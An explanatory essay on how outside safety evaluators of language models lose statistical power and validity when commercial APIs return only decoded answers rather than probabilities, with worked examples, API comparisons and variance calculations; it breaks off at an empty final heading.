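# What safety evaluations lose when they see a model's answers but not its probabilities

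## Probabilities, samples and decoded answers

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes, for every possible next piece of text, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots and coding assistants produce replies by running such a program repeatedly, adding one piece each time. Developers, governments and independent researchers run safety evaluations to test whether a model discriminates, gives dangerous help, or offers reasons that had little to do with its answer. Many of these tests measure something about the probabilities. But an outside evaluator who uses a leading model through its commercial interface often gets only the finished text, because, as *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports, newer closed models increasingly restrict access to the probabilities. The evaluator then has to work from answers, usually by checking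 whether two of them match. How much information the evaluator loses depends on how the model turns probabilities into text.

### From prompt to text

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the network computes one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns the whole set into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

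$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the total equal one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Evaluators mostly handle the logarithms of such figures, the log-probabilities, because the probability of a long text is a product of many small numbers and logarithms turn the product into a sum.

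The program then has to pick a token, a step called decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the toy model continues with "all" every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the model continues with "all" 44% of the time, "the" 33% of the time, and so on. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end. The chosen tokens form the decoded answer.

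Most systems adjust the probabilities and then sample from them. The most common adjustment is to divide every logit by a number, called the temperature, before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words nearly equally likely. Users who want greedy decoding usually approximate it by setting the temperature to zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other controls, which remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold, typically 0.9 to 0.95.

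The same paper points out that greedy decoding can miss a more probable text because it maximizes the probability of the next token, not of the whole text. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 but no second token after it has probability above 0.3, while another opening token has probability 0.4 and can be followed by a token with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first opening token and produces a two-token text with probability 0.18 at most, while the best text starting with the other token has probability 0.36.

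### Five readings of the same model

An evaluator might get any of five things out of this process, and they differ a good deal in what they reveal.

String scoring is the richest of these. The evaluator chooses a text and gets the probability the model assigns to it, whether or not the model would ever write it. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure. The evaluator appends the chosen text to the prompt, runs the model once over the whole, and adds up the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens, each given everything before it. One run is enough because the network computes a distribution at every position simultaneously. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this is useful. A camper who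 forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something. To test whether a model's text is consistent with the physical world, it helps to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the filling, and its top prediction may well be neither. Every extra token adds another negative term to the sum, so raw scores favour short answers, and evaluators must decide whether and how to correct for length.

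Some interfaces return only the log-probabilities of the tokens that the model generated, perhaps with a few runners-up at each position. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes a workaround for two such closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which is to ask a yes-or-no question and compare the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first generated token. This shows how probable "yes" is relative to "no" when the answer is one token long and the interface returns both candidates. It does not give the probability of a longer text that the evaluator chooses, and the paper describes the proxy as weaker than its main method. Each log-probability is also conditional on all the text before it, so a "yes" that follows three paragraphs arguing for "yes" will look nearly certain, even if the question was open at the start.

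An evaluator without log-probabilities can estimate the probability of "yes" by sending the same prompt many times and calculating the share of "yes" replies. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of AI cheating on exercises, uses this method when an interface gives no usable probabilities. Its detector uses 30 calls, and even if all 30 replies are identical, the chance that the next one differs could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) criticizes repeated sampling as less efficient than reading a probability in a single pass. Sampling does have an advantage over token probabilities when an answer can be worded in many ways, because replies can be counted by meaning without anyone having to list the wordings first.

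A single greedy answer shows which token was most probable at each step, but not by how much. A "yes" with probability 0.51 looks the same as a "yes" with probability 0.99.

The last case is a single answer drawn under unknown settings, as in an ordinary chat window. It might be the model's most probable answer or its fifth most probable. If two prompts produce different answers, the evaluator cannot tell whether the change in the prompt or random sampling caused the difference. Michaelov and colleagues observe that closed interfaces do not generally show their decoding strategy, that hidden instructions and filters may also shape the text, and that even interfaces with some decoding controls do not offer fully deterministic generation. They still allow one use for such an answer, as proof that the system can produce that output.

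### Access levels

Auditors classify an evaluator's access to a system as black-box, grey-box or white-box. The terms come from security testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adapted them to AI. With black-box access, an evaluator can write inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as log-probabilities. White-box access is full access, which includes the weights (the numbers that training sets), the activations (the intermediate values the network computes on a given input), and the ability to retrain the model. An evaluator with white-box access can produce all five readings.

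Some of the five kinds of access count as black-box and others as grey-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes both log-probabilities and control over the sampling algorithm as grey-box. Under this scheme, even requesting a greedy answer takes more than black-box access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses a finer scale that starts with the output alone, followed by logits or log-probabilities, and then the network's hidden layers one at a time, from last to first.

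*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box evidence as the minimum an auditor needs, partly because it faithfully reflects how the system would behave in practice. This is a strength because users receive text and never see probabilities, but it holds only if the auditor's requests run under the same settings as the users' requests.

### A worked example

Which reading is good enough depends on the estimand, the exact quantity a measurement is meant to estimate. Evaluators often leave it unstated. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, gives a simple example in which a model's score on a set of test questions can estimate its accuracy on those questions or on the larger population of questions like them. The uncertainty differs between these two estimates, even though the score may be the same.

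Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a safety test defined on probabilities in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model generate templates for 96 decision questions, on subjects such as loans, visas and job offers. After reviewing the templates by hand, they kept the 70 that were properly built, with "yes" always the good outcome for the person described. They then varied the person's age, race and gender to make 9,450 prompts, and recorded the probability Claude 2.0 gave to "yes" immediately after each prompt. They measured the shift in the log-odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". They found shifts in favour of women, non-binary people and non-white people, and against older people. All of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

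As an invented example, suppose a model answers "yes" to a question of this kind with probability 0.92, and changing a detail in the prompt lowers that to 0.55. The probability fell by 0.37 and the log-odds by 2.24. This is a large shift, since on Tamkin and colleagues' scale a shift of 1.0 is enough to move an even chance to 0.73. Here is what an evaluator would record under each reading, if "yes" and "no" are the only answers with non-negligible probability.

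| Reading | Original prompt | Changed prompt | What the comparison gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| String scoring of "yes" | 0.92 | 0.55 | A fall of 0.37 |
| Log-probability of a generated "yes" | −0.08 | −0.60 | The same fall, after conversion |
| 100 samples each, temperature 1 | About 92 "yes" | About 55 "yes" | A fall of about 0.37, with a standard error of 0.06 |
| One greedy answer each | "yes" | "yes" | Perfect agreement |
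| One answer each, settings unknown | "yes" or "no" | "yes" or "no" | A match 54% of the time, if the temperature happens to be 1 |

Agreement is the share of cases in which two decoded answers are the same. It is 100% in the greedy row, so an evaluator who saw only that row would report that the change made no difference. The 54% in the bottom row is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two samples from the original prompt would match only 85% of the time, a rate called self-agreement.

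The greedy row shows binarization, the replacement of a graded quantity with a yes or no. Greedy decoding of a two-way question reveals only which side of 0.5 the probability lies on. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) demonstrates this with four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The experimenters added the same large bonus to the logits of two answer labels, A and B, so that each model could in effect produce nothing else, and compared the label it produced with its hidden score. The label matched the side of the threshold the score was on in 100% of queries, and it carried no further information about the score.

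Agreement can also exaggerate a small change. Had the probability of "yes" fallen from 0.52 to 0.48, the greedy answer would have flipped to "no", and agreement would have recorded a complete reversal for a change of 0.04. Counting flips therefore misses large shifts that leave the answer unchanged and exaggerates small ones that flip it. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel and Heess (2024) raised this objection to tests of whether a model's explanations reflect what drove its predictions. Earlier metrics had counted only binary changes in the prediction. They instead measured the total shift in probability across all the labels, which captured aspects of faithfulness in Llama 2 models that the older test missed.

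### Power and validity

Three graded quantities matter most for safety. Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer, or a stand-in for it. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor needs to know whether the top suggestion is nearly certain or barely ahead of the next. Sensitivity is how far the answer distribution moves when someone changes the input in a specified way. Whether a model discriminates by age is a question about sensitivity. Sufficiency is how much of the model's support for its answer remains when the prompt contains only the stated reason or selected evidence. It partly determines whether an overseer can treat a model's written reasons as the basis of its decision.

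Losing the probabilities can damage a measurement of any of these in two ways, which need different remedies. One is a loss of statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. The 100 samples per prompt in the table estimate the right quantity, but noisily. Using 10,000 samples reduces the standard error from 0.06 to 0.006, so more data fixes the problem but takes money and time.

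The other is a loss of validity, in which the evaluation estimates the wrong quantity and more data only makes that estimate more precise. Greedy decoding will return "yes" to both prompts in the example however often the evaluator repeats them. Adding thousands of new questions does not help either, because it gives a precise estimate of the share of answers that flip, which is a legitimate estimand but not the average fall in probability.

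Unknown sampling settings have the same effect, but less visibly. The two prompts in the example would yield "yes" about 100% and 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and 77% and 53% of the time at a temperature of 2. An evaluator who assumed a temperature of 1 would conclude that the probability had fallen by 0.12 at the lower temperature and 0.25 at the higher, and even ten thousand samples would not bring either figure closer to 0.37. If the evaluation is meant to measure what users of the finished product receive, however, samples at the product's own settings are the valid measure, and the raw probability would be misleading.

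Asking the model about its probabilities in words does not solve this problem. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompted judgments with directly measured probabilities in six models, across tasks such as predicting the next word and choosing the more grammatical of two sentences. The two did not match, and the match generally worsened as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which borrows its framework from economists' surveys of what people would pay for things, notes that a language model's reliability is easy to test because anyone can sample it repeatedly, but validity needs separate tests.

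How much extra data can make up for missing access seems to depend on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each one's number of queries, computing capacity and depth of access. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access for estimating the gap in a classifier's average predictions between two groups, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to a different input as the real one. The audited models were small classifiers trained for the study, so the exact trade-offs will not carry over to a commercial chatbot. The contrast still gives auditors reason to work out whether more queries can make up for the access they lack before adding them.

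## What commercial model interfaces return in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models through application programming interfaces (APIs). A customer's program sends a prompt, along with settings such as the temperature, and gets back a reply. Outside evaluators mostly use the same APIs as other customers, so they can measure only what those settings allow. In late 2026 the APIs for the companies' flagship models reject or ignore most of the settings an evaluator would use to learn about probabilities.

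A prefill is text that the evaluator writes as the start of the model's reply and that the model must continue. Prefilling "The answer is" makes the model answer immediately and in a predictable place. Reasoning, which Anthropic and Google call thinking, is text that the model generates to work through a problem before it answers. An evaluator may want to turn reasoning off to see what the model answers without it, or may want to read it in full.

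The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Google's *Thinking*, and Google's guides to changing Gemini versions. The dates are release dates from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* and Google's list of API changes. OpenAI's guide has no date. "Not stated" means that the company's guide does not cover the point.

| Model | Log-probabilities | Temperature and top-p | Prefill | Turning reasoning off | Reasoning text |
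|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November 2026) | Not stated | Customers must omit them, and some values return an error | Returns an error | Returns an error | Summaries |
| GPT-6 Astra (undated guide, late 2026) | Unavailable | Unavailable | Not stated | Impossible, lowest setting is "low" | Not stated |
| GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna (same guide) | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off | Not stated | Possible, with the setting "none" | Not stated |
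| Gemini 3.6 Flash (21 July 2026) | Not stated | The API ignores them | Returns an error | Impossible, lowest setting is "minimal" | Summaries |
| Gemini 4 Argon (13 October 2026) | Not stated | Customers must remove them | Returns an error | Impossible, lowest setting is "low" | Summaries |

It is unclear whether Gemini 4 returns log-probabilities. In its guide for the four Gemini 4 models, Google lists many settings for customers to remove. Log-probabilities are not among them, but Google doesn't list them as available there either.

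### Errors, silent changes and partial access

Anthropic tells customers to leave out the sampling settings but does not specify which values fail. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also sells Claude, and its page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the permitted values for the previous version. The only temperature a customer can request is 1.0, and the only top-p is 0.99. A request cannot set both, and top-k is unavailable. Anthropic says the interface of Fable 5.2 matches that of 5.1, so a request for temperature zero should fail on both.

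According to Google, the API ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and will return an error only for later generations of models. Ignoring these settings is worse for an evaluator than returning an error, because a script that requests temperature zero runs normally but returns random draws, which the evaluator may then report as the model's most probable answers.

An unedited script can also run into this problem. On 8 October 2026, Google began routing Gemini API requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. Google had already advised against using the sampling settings with 3.5 Flash, but the API only began ignoring them with 3.6 Flash and a smaller model released the same day. An evaluator who ran the same test in September and again in late October could have got a different model and decoding method the second time, under the same model name.

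OpenAI lets customers choose how much a model reasons, and tells them to remove temperature, top-p and the request for log-probabilities at any level other than "none". Evaluators can still get log-probabilities from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at that level, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer it. Terra defaults to "medium", so its log-probabilities describe a configuration that most of its users may never see. A shift in the probability of "yes" measured at "none" might grow, shrink or disappear when the model reasons first.

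Asking a model in the prompt to skip its reasoning does not reliably turn reasoning off. In Anthropic's tests, lines such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. Claude Opus 5, an older model, accepts an API request to turn reasoning off at high effort or lower, but it has the same limits on prefill and sampling. Since 5 October, Anthropic's API has reported which models accept such a request, so an evaluator can check before designing a test.

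Google lists 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite as the only Gemini models whose thinking can be turned off. In September 2026 it limited the 2.5 models on its Gemini API to customers who had already used them. Google also warns that a model with thinking enabled may answer some requests without it, so two identical requests can differ in whether the model reasoned.

Customers can read only a summary of the model's reasoning. Fable 5.2 returns one only if the customer asks for it, and Google offers similar summaries for Gemini 2.5 and later. An evaluator checking whether the reasoning supports the answer is therefore reading a different text from the one the model used.

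Anthropic and Google both suggest using instructions instead of prefill. In Google's example, a customer who used to start the model's reply to a translation request with "Translation:" would instead tell the model to output only the translation. Instructions work well enough for formatting but are weaker for measurement, because they only make the opening words likely, while a prefill fixes them. Losing prefill also removes a direct way to test whether a stated reason is enough to produce an answer.

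### From string scoring to text alone

Evaluators once had much better access to leading commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and Jurassic-1, from 2021, gave probabilities for tokens the user chose, so evaluators could score strings. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since those two that has offered either these probabilities or the full distribution over next tokens.

Some later models still returned the log-probability of each generated token, sometimes with a few alternatives. This was enough for the yes-or-no workaround on GPT-4o, but not for scoring an arbitrary text. As reasoning models spread, the companies restricted their interfaces further. Anthropic had removed sampling parameters by Claude Opus 4.8, Google deprecated them on 21 July 2026, and OpenAI's top GPT-6 models offer neither sampling parameters nor log-probabilities.

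In these documents, Google explains its rules by telling customers that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results". OpenAI and Anthropic give no reason for theirs. Three other explanations are plausible, but they are inferences.

One reason for a company to withhold probabilities is that they can reveal details of a model whose design it wants to keep secret. A network computes its logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, from a much shorter list of numbers in its last hidden layer. Someone who collects enough complete sets of log-probabilities can work out how long that list is and learn something about the weights that convert it into logits.

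Competitors could also use the probabilities to copy a model by training a smaller one to imitate it. A whole distribution carries more information per query than one sampled answer. Raw reasoning also helps with imitation, and Anthropic guards its reasoning text in two ways. Fable 5.2 has a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction", and the hidden reasoning it returns to one customer's account does not work in an unrelated account. Anthropic does not connect either measure to the limits on sampling.

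The third possible explanation is that reasoning makes the probability of the final answer harder to interpret. Suppose three quarters of a model's reasoning runs end in an argument for "yes", after which "yes" has probability 0.99, and the rest end in an argument for "no", after which "yes" has probability 0.05. The model answers "yes" about 76% of the time, but the log-probability of "yes" in any single run would never correspond to a figure near 0.76. OpenAI's rule fits this explanation, since it removes log-probabilities exactly when reasoning is on. It also fits the other two, because log-probabilities for hidden reasoning would reveal more than log-probabilities for a short reply.

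### Two random draws

At temperature zero, a model returns roughly its most probable answer, so when two prompts get different answers, the change in the prompt usually mattered. An evaluator who cannot set the temperature is comparing two randomly sampled answers instead.

In the earlier example, two answers sampled from the same prompt disagree about 15% of the time. Across 70 questions of this kind, an evaluator would expect about ten disagreements even if the prompts stayed the same. If ten answers changed after the evaluator swapped age or gender, that would therefore be no evidence of discrimination, unless the evaluator had also repeated the original prompts and found fewer disagreements.

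Google suggests that customers who want more deterministic output write explicit rules into the system instruction, which accompanies each prompt. This may make the replies more uniform, but it does so by changing the model's input, so an evaluator could not assume that the new replies match the most probable replies to the original input.

Repeating each prompt many times helps, but what the share of "yes" replies estimates depends on the provider. If AWS's values also apply to Fable 5.2, its replies are sampled at temperature 1 with little or no top-p truncation, and the share estimates the probability of "yes" averaged over all the reasoning the model might have produced. Google publishes no equivalent figure for Gemini, and a model that manages its own sampling might use different settings for different requests. Gemini's share still estimates how often customers receive a "yes", but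 it can't be treated as the model's own probability.

Repeating a prompt also costs more on a model that always reasons, because customers pay for the reasoning tokens. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. Tamkin and colleagues' discrimination test has 9,450 prompts and originally needed one probability for each. Drawing 100 answers to each prompt from Fable 5.2 instead would cost $18,900 for output alone if each reply took 500 tokens.

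### Changing versions and hidden components

Michaelov and colleagues identify three problems in research on closed models, two of which are restricted information and versioning. Providers update and retire models on their own schedules, so an evaluation of today's model may not apply to the one people use tomorrow. The paper cites a test of whether models could identify prime numbers, in which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available, so nobody can repeat the test on that model.

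The pace has not slowed since. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and replaced it eight weeks later, on 8 October, automatically redirecting requests for the old model to 3.8 Flash. A careful evaluation can take longer than that to publish. Michaelov and colleagues argue that a provider could solve most of the problem by letting users pick an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving assurances that it has done both. They know of no provider that does all three. Some providers make partial commitments. For example, AWS promises not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, a year after its launch.

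The third problem is that customers use a system in which the model is only one component. Besides filters and hidden instructions, the system may include web search or a calculator. An evaluator who sees only the final text cannot tell which component produced a behaviour, which the paper calls the credit assignment problem. For example, a model that is bad at arithmetic may appear good at it because the system uses a calculator.

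In November 2026, Anthropic announced in its documentation that text from several Claude models carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as AI-generated. It said text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the watermark when a customer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k, which suggests that the watermark is applied during sampling. If so, even a reply at temperature 1 may not be an ordinary random draw from the model's probabilities, although a well-designed watermark need not change how often each answer appears.

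How much these problems matter depends on what an evaluator wants to claim. Michaelov and colleagues argue that evaluating a closed system as a complete product would require only stable versions. Comparing the underlying models would also require separating each one from the rest of its system, and explaining their behaviour from outputs would require the missing probabilities as well. A safety evaluator can treat the filters as part of the product when testing whether a chatbot gives users dangerous instructions. That does not work for testing whether training removed the model's tendency to give them, because a filter might be blocking replies that the model still produces.

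### Where probabilities are still available

Michaelov and colleagues recommend that researchers use open-weight models wherever possible. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power has white-box access, and can keep the same version indefinitely. Researchers without the hardware can use a company that hosts open-weight models, and some of these companies, including Hugging Face, return log-probabilities and allow control over generation. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open models.

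This advice is better suited to general questions about how language models work than to safety evaluation. An exact probability from another model does not show whether Fable 5.2 discriminates. Michaelov and colleagues accept that studies of possible harms should look at the systems people use. For an evaluator who needs a rate or an effect size, an open-weight model is mainly useful for checking whether a method based on decoded answers gives the same result as one based on probabilities.

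A new kind of commercial service, the decision endpoint, does return probabilities. It takes a question with a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each one. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested three of these services in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*: Jev (released on 15 September 2026), Cloudflare's Clef Flash, and Perplexity Decider. For a choice between two texts, each service returns the chosen option, the probability of each option, and a separate confidence figure. For a rating, it returns a score and a probability for each level of the scale.

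Jev's developer, TypeSafe, says the model computes these probabilities in parallel instead of generating text, and reports that it was 194 times faster and 445 times cheaper than the language-model set-ups it was compared with. An evaluator can use such a service to judge large numbers of replies and see which judgments were close. These probabilities still need checking, since Agrawal and Mamidi found that they changed when only the presentation of a question changed. Jev also gives no explanation or reasoning for an evaluator to inspect. Such services are separate from the model being evaluated and give probabilities only for their own decisions, so an evaluator cannot use them to find out how close GPT-6 Astra came to giving a different answer.

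## How much statistical power is lost when a probability becomes a yes or no

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers loses information about its probabilities. Greedy decoding rounds each probability to a yes or no, while sampling adds random noise. Standard results in statistics give the size of both losses, which depend heavily on how close the probability is to 0 or 1.

### Rounding a graded score

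Suppose an evaluator asks a model many yes-or-no questions to find out whether an update has moved its answers towards "no". Each question's score is the log-odds of "yes", and the scores follow a normal distribution. If the scores are measured in units of their standard deviation, the average of n scores has a variance of 1/n. An evaluator who sees only the model's greedy answers can measure only the share of questions with scores above zero, the point where "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

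Let c be the distance from the average score to that threshold, again in standard deviations. Write φ(c) for the height of the standard normal curve at c and Φ(c) for the area to its left. If the average moves by a small amount d, the share of "yes" answers moves by about φ(c)d. The share has a variance of Φ(c)(1−Φ(c))/n. To convert the share into an estimate of the average, the evaluator divides by φ(c), which divides the variance by φ(c)². Comparing the result with 1/n gives the relative efficiency of the rounded answers:

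$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\varphi(c)^2}{\Phi(c)\,(1-\Phi(c))}$$

An efficiency of 64% means that 100 greedy answers are worth as much as 64 graded scores.

| Distance from average to threshold | Share of answers on the commoner side | Efficiency | Greedy answers worth 100 graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 69% | 58% | 172 |
| 1 standard deviation | 84% | 44% | 228 |
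| 1.5 standard deviations | 93% | 27% | 372 |
| 2 standard deviations | 98% | 13% | 763 |

Many safety tests belong near the bottom of the table, because developers train models to give the safe answer nearly every time. If a model gives the safe answer on 98% of questions, an evaluator who sees only greedy answers needs almost eight times as many questions to detect the same small shift as one who sees the probabilities.

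Psychologists have argued about this for decades because they often split people into "high" and "low" scorers on a graded test. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, derived the same factors for correlations. To detect a correlation of 0.30 with 80% power, a researcher needs 84 cases with graded scores and 133 after splitting one variable at its mean. If both variables are split, a sample of 80 has the power of about 32 graded cases. An evaluator who correlates the greedy answers to two prompts faces the same loss, because both sets of answers have been thresholded. Nearly twenty years after Cohen's paper, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the practice of dichotomization of quantitative variables*, still found the practice common in social, developmental and clinical psychology.

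One objection is that real scores are rarely normal. The blog discussion *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026) includes the reply that a researcher who distrusts the normal distribution can use the Mann–Whitney test, which relies only on the order of the scores and keeps 95% of the efficiency of the usual t-test. This test is far more efficient than splitting the scores in two, but an evaluator needs graded scores to put the questions in order.

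Cohen also conceded that splitting a continuous variable in two can help when the underlying relationship is a step. He thought such data were uncommon in the behavioural sciences, but they may be less so in language models. If a model almost always refuses some requests and almost always complies with the rest, its greedy answers preserve most of the information in its probabilities.

### Replacing a probability with draws

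Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the arithmetic for sampled answers. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, treated the questions in a test as a random selection from a much larger population of possible questions. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. With n questions and K independent answers to each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{E\big(p(1-p)\big)}{K}\right]$$

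The first term arises because questions differ in difficulty and the evaluator sampled only n of them. The second comes from randomness in the model's answer to each question. Sampling more answers per question shrinks the second term, and reading p directly removes it. Charnock and colleagues cite this result in arguing that outside evaluators should get log-probabilities.

For example, the probabilities for 1,000 questions might follow a Beta(7,3) distribution, a hump-shaped curve between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.70. About nine in ten of the questions would have a probability between 0.4 and 0.9. Var(p) is 0.019, and the average of p(1−p) is 0.191, ten times as large.

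| Record for each question | Expected score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.70 | 0.0044 |
| Ten sampled answers | 0.70 | 0.0062 |
| One sampled answer | 0.70 | 0.0145 |
| One greedy answer | 0.91 | 0.0090 |

With one sampled answer per question, the variance is 11 times what it would be with exact probabilities, so the evaluator would need 11,000 questions to get the precision that exact probabilities give with 1,000. The variance falls to twice the exact-probability figure with ten sampled answers per question.

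With a fixed number of calls, asking new questions gives a more precise estimate than repeating old ones. Asking 10,000 questions once each gives a standard error of 0.0046, while asking 1,000 questions ten times each gives 0.0062. Miller warns against treating all 10,000 answers from the second design as independent. An evaluator who did so would report a standard error of 0.0046 for it too, and the error bars would be too narrow.

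If the evaluator only wants the score on these 1,000 questions, the narrower of the two estimands in NIST's example, variation between questions no longer counts as error. Exact probabilities then give the score with no sampling error, while sampling one answer per question leaves a standard error of 0.0138.

The benefit of exact probabilities also depends on how widely the probabilities vary across questions. Miller's example spreads them evenly from 0 to 1, so many questions have probabilities close to 0 or 1 and add little noise. Exact probabilities then reduce the variance by two thirds, compared with 91% in the Beta(7,3) example. Sampling two answers per question achieves half of that two-thirds reduction, and sampling six achieves five sixths of it.

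Exact probabilities don't remove the uncertainty that comes from using similar questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. Tamkin and colleagues' discrimination test has a similar structure, with 9,450 prompts built from 70 templates. An evaluator who wants to generalize to other kinds of decision has an effective sample size closer to 70 than to 9,450, even if they know every probability exactly.

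Miller recommends token probabilities only for tests in which the model answers immediately. When a model reasons first, the variation between reasoning chains is part of the result, so the evaluator has to sample answers.

### Why greedy decoding does not solve the problem

Setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) eliminates the second term by removing the random draws, but it also moves the score on the same questions from 0.70 to 0.91, as the table shows. If each question has one right and one wrong answer, the greedy answer is right whenever p is above 0.5, and 91% of the Beta(7,3) distribution lies above 0.5. The evaluator would report a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.89 to 0.93, well above the true average of 0.70.

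The bias makes a model look safer than it is when the harmful answer is usually the less likely one. If p is the probability of a safe answer, users who get sampled replies would receive a harmful answer 30% of the time, while the greedy test would give a rate of 9%.

Rounding can also increase the variance between questions, even though it is meant to reduce variance. In Miller's example with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, rounding each one to 0 or 1 raises the variance from 1/12 to 1/4. When the probabilities run from 1/3 to 1, rounding moves the average from 2/3 to 3/4 and increases the variance between questions fivefold. Miller advises leaving the temperature alone unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the new setting.

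AWS accepts only a temperature of 1.0 for Claude Fable 5.1, but this restriction doesn't hurt an evaluator who would have followed Miller's advice anyway. The lack of log-probabilities matters more, because on questions like these it multiplies the variance of a single-answer test by 11.

### Comparing two prompts on the same questions

Safety evaluators often want to measure a difference, such as the effect of changing a person's age in a loan application. Miller recommends subtracting one version's score from the other's on each question. Hard questions tend to be hard in both versions, so much of the variation between questions cancels. The random noise from sampling answers does not cancel, because each answer is drawn independently.

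For two sets of scores A and B, the number of questions needed to detect an average difference of δ is

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

where ω² is the variance of the true differences between paired scores, σ² is the average sampling noise on a question, and K is again the number of answers per question. The z values depend on the false-positive rate and power the evaluator wants, and the first factor is about 7.85 for the usual 5% and 80%.

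If the probabilities are evenly spread and the two sets have a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator needs 727 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points with exact probabilities, about 1,020 with ten answers to each prompt, and about 3,630 with one. Miller gives 969 for the exact case because of an arithmetic error. Pairing reduces the variance in this example from 1/6 to 1/12, but the paper gives 1/9.

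Greedy answers behave differently in a paired test because only questions near the decision boundary can flip. If a prompt change lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 0.2 on each of the 1,000 Beta(7,3) questions, the average probability falls by 0.039. Greedy answers flip only on the roughly 59 questions where the probability started between 0.50 and 0.55. The other roughly 941 answers stay the same, even though the probability fell on those questions too.

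In this case, 59 flips in the same direction are more than enough to show that something changed, though they overstate the fall as 0.059. With one sampled answer per prompt, the standard error of the difference would be 0.020, and the evaluator would have only about an even chance of detecting the change.

Greedy decoding usually misses the shift when the model is further from the boundary. Suppose the probability of a safe answer varies across questions as Beta(18,2), with an average of 0.90. The same shift of 0.2 raises the average chance of an unsafe answer from 10.0% to 11.8%, a relative increase of nearly a fifth, but only about one question in 6,500 starts close enough to 0.5 to flip. An evaluator with 1,000 questions would see no change in the greedy answers about 86% of the time. Sampling ten answers per question would detect the shift about 99% of the time.

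Both examples assume that every question shifts by the same amount. Real shifts vary, and some greedy answers would flip in the opposite direction. This variation makes the change harder to detect with either greedy answers or exact probabilities, but the probabilities still show a shift on every question.

### Evidence from benchmarks

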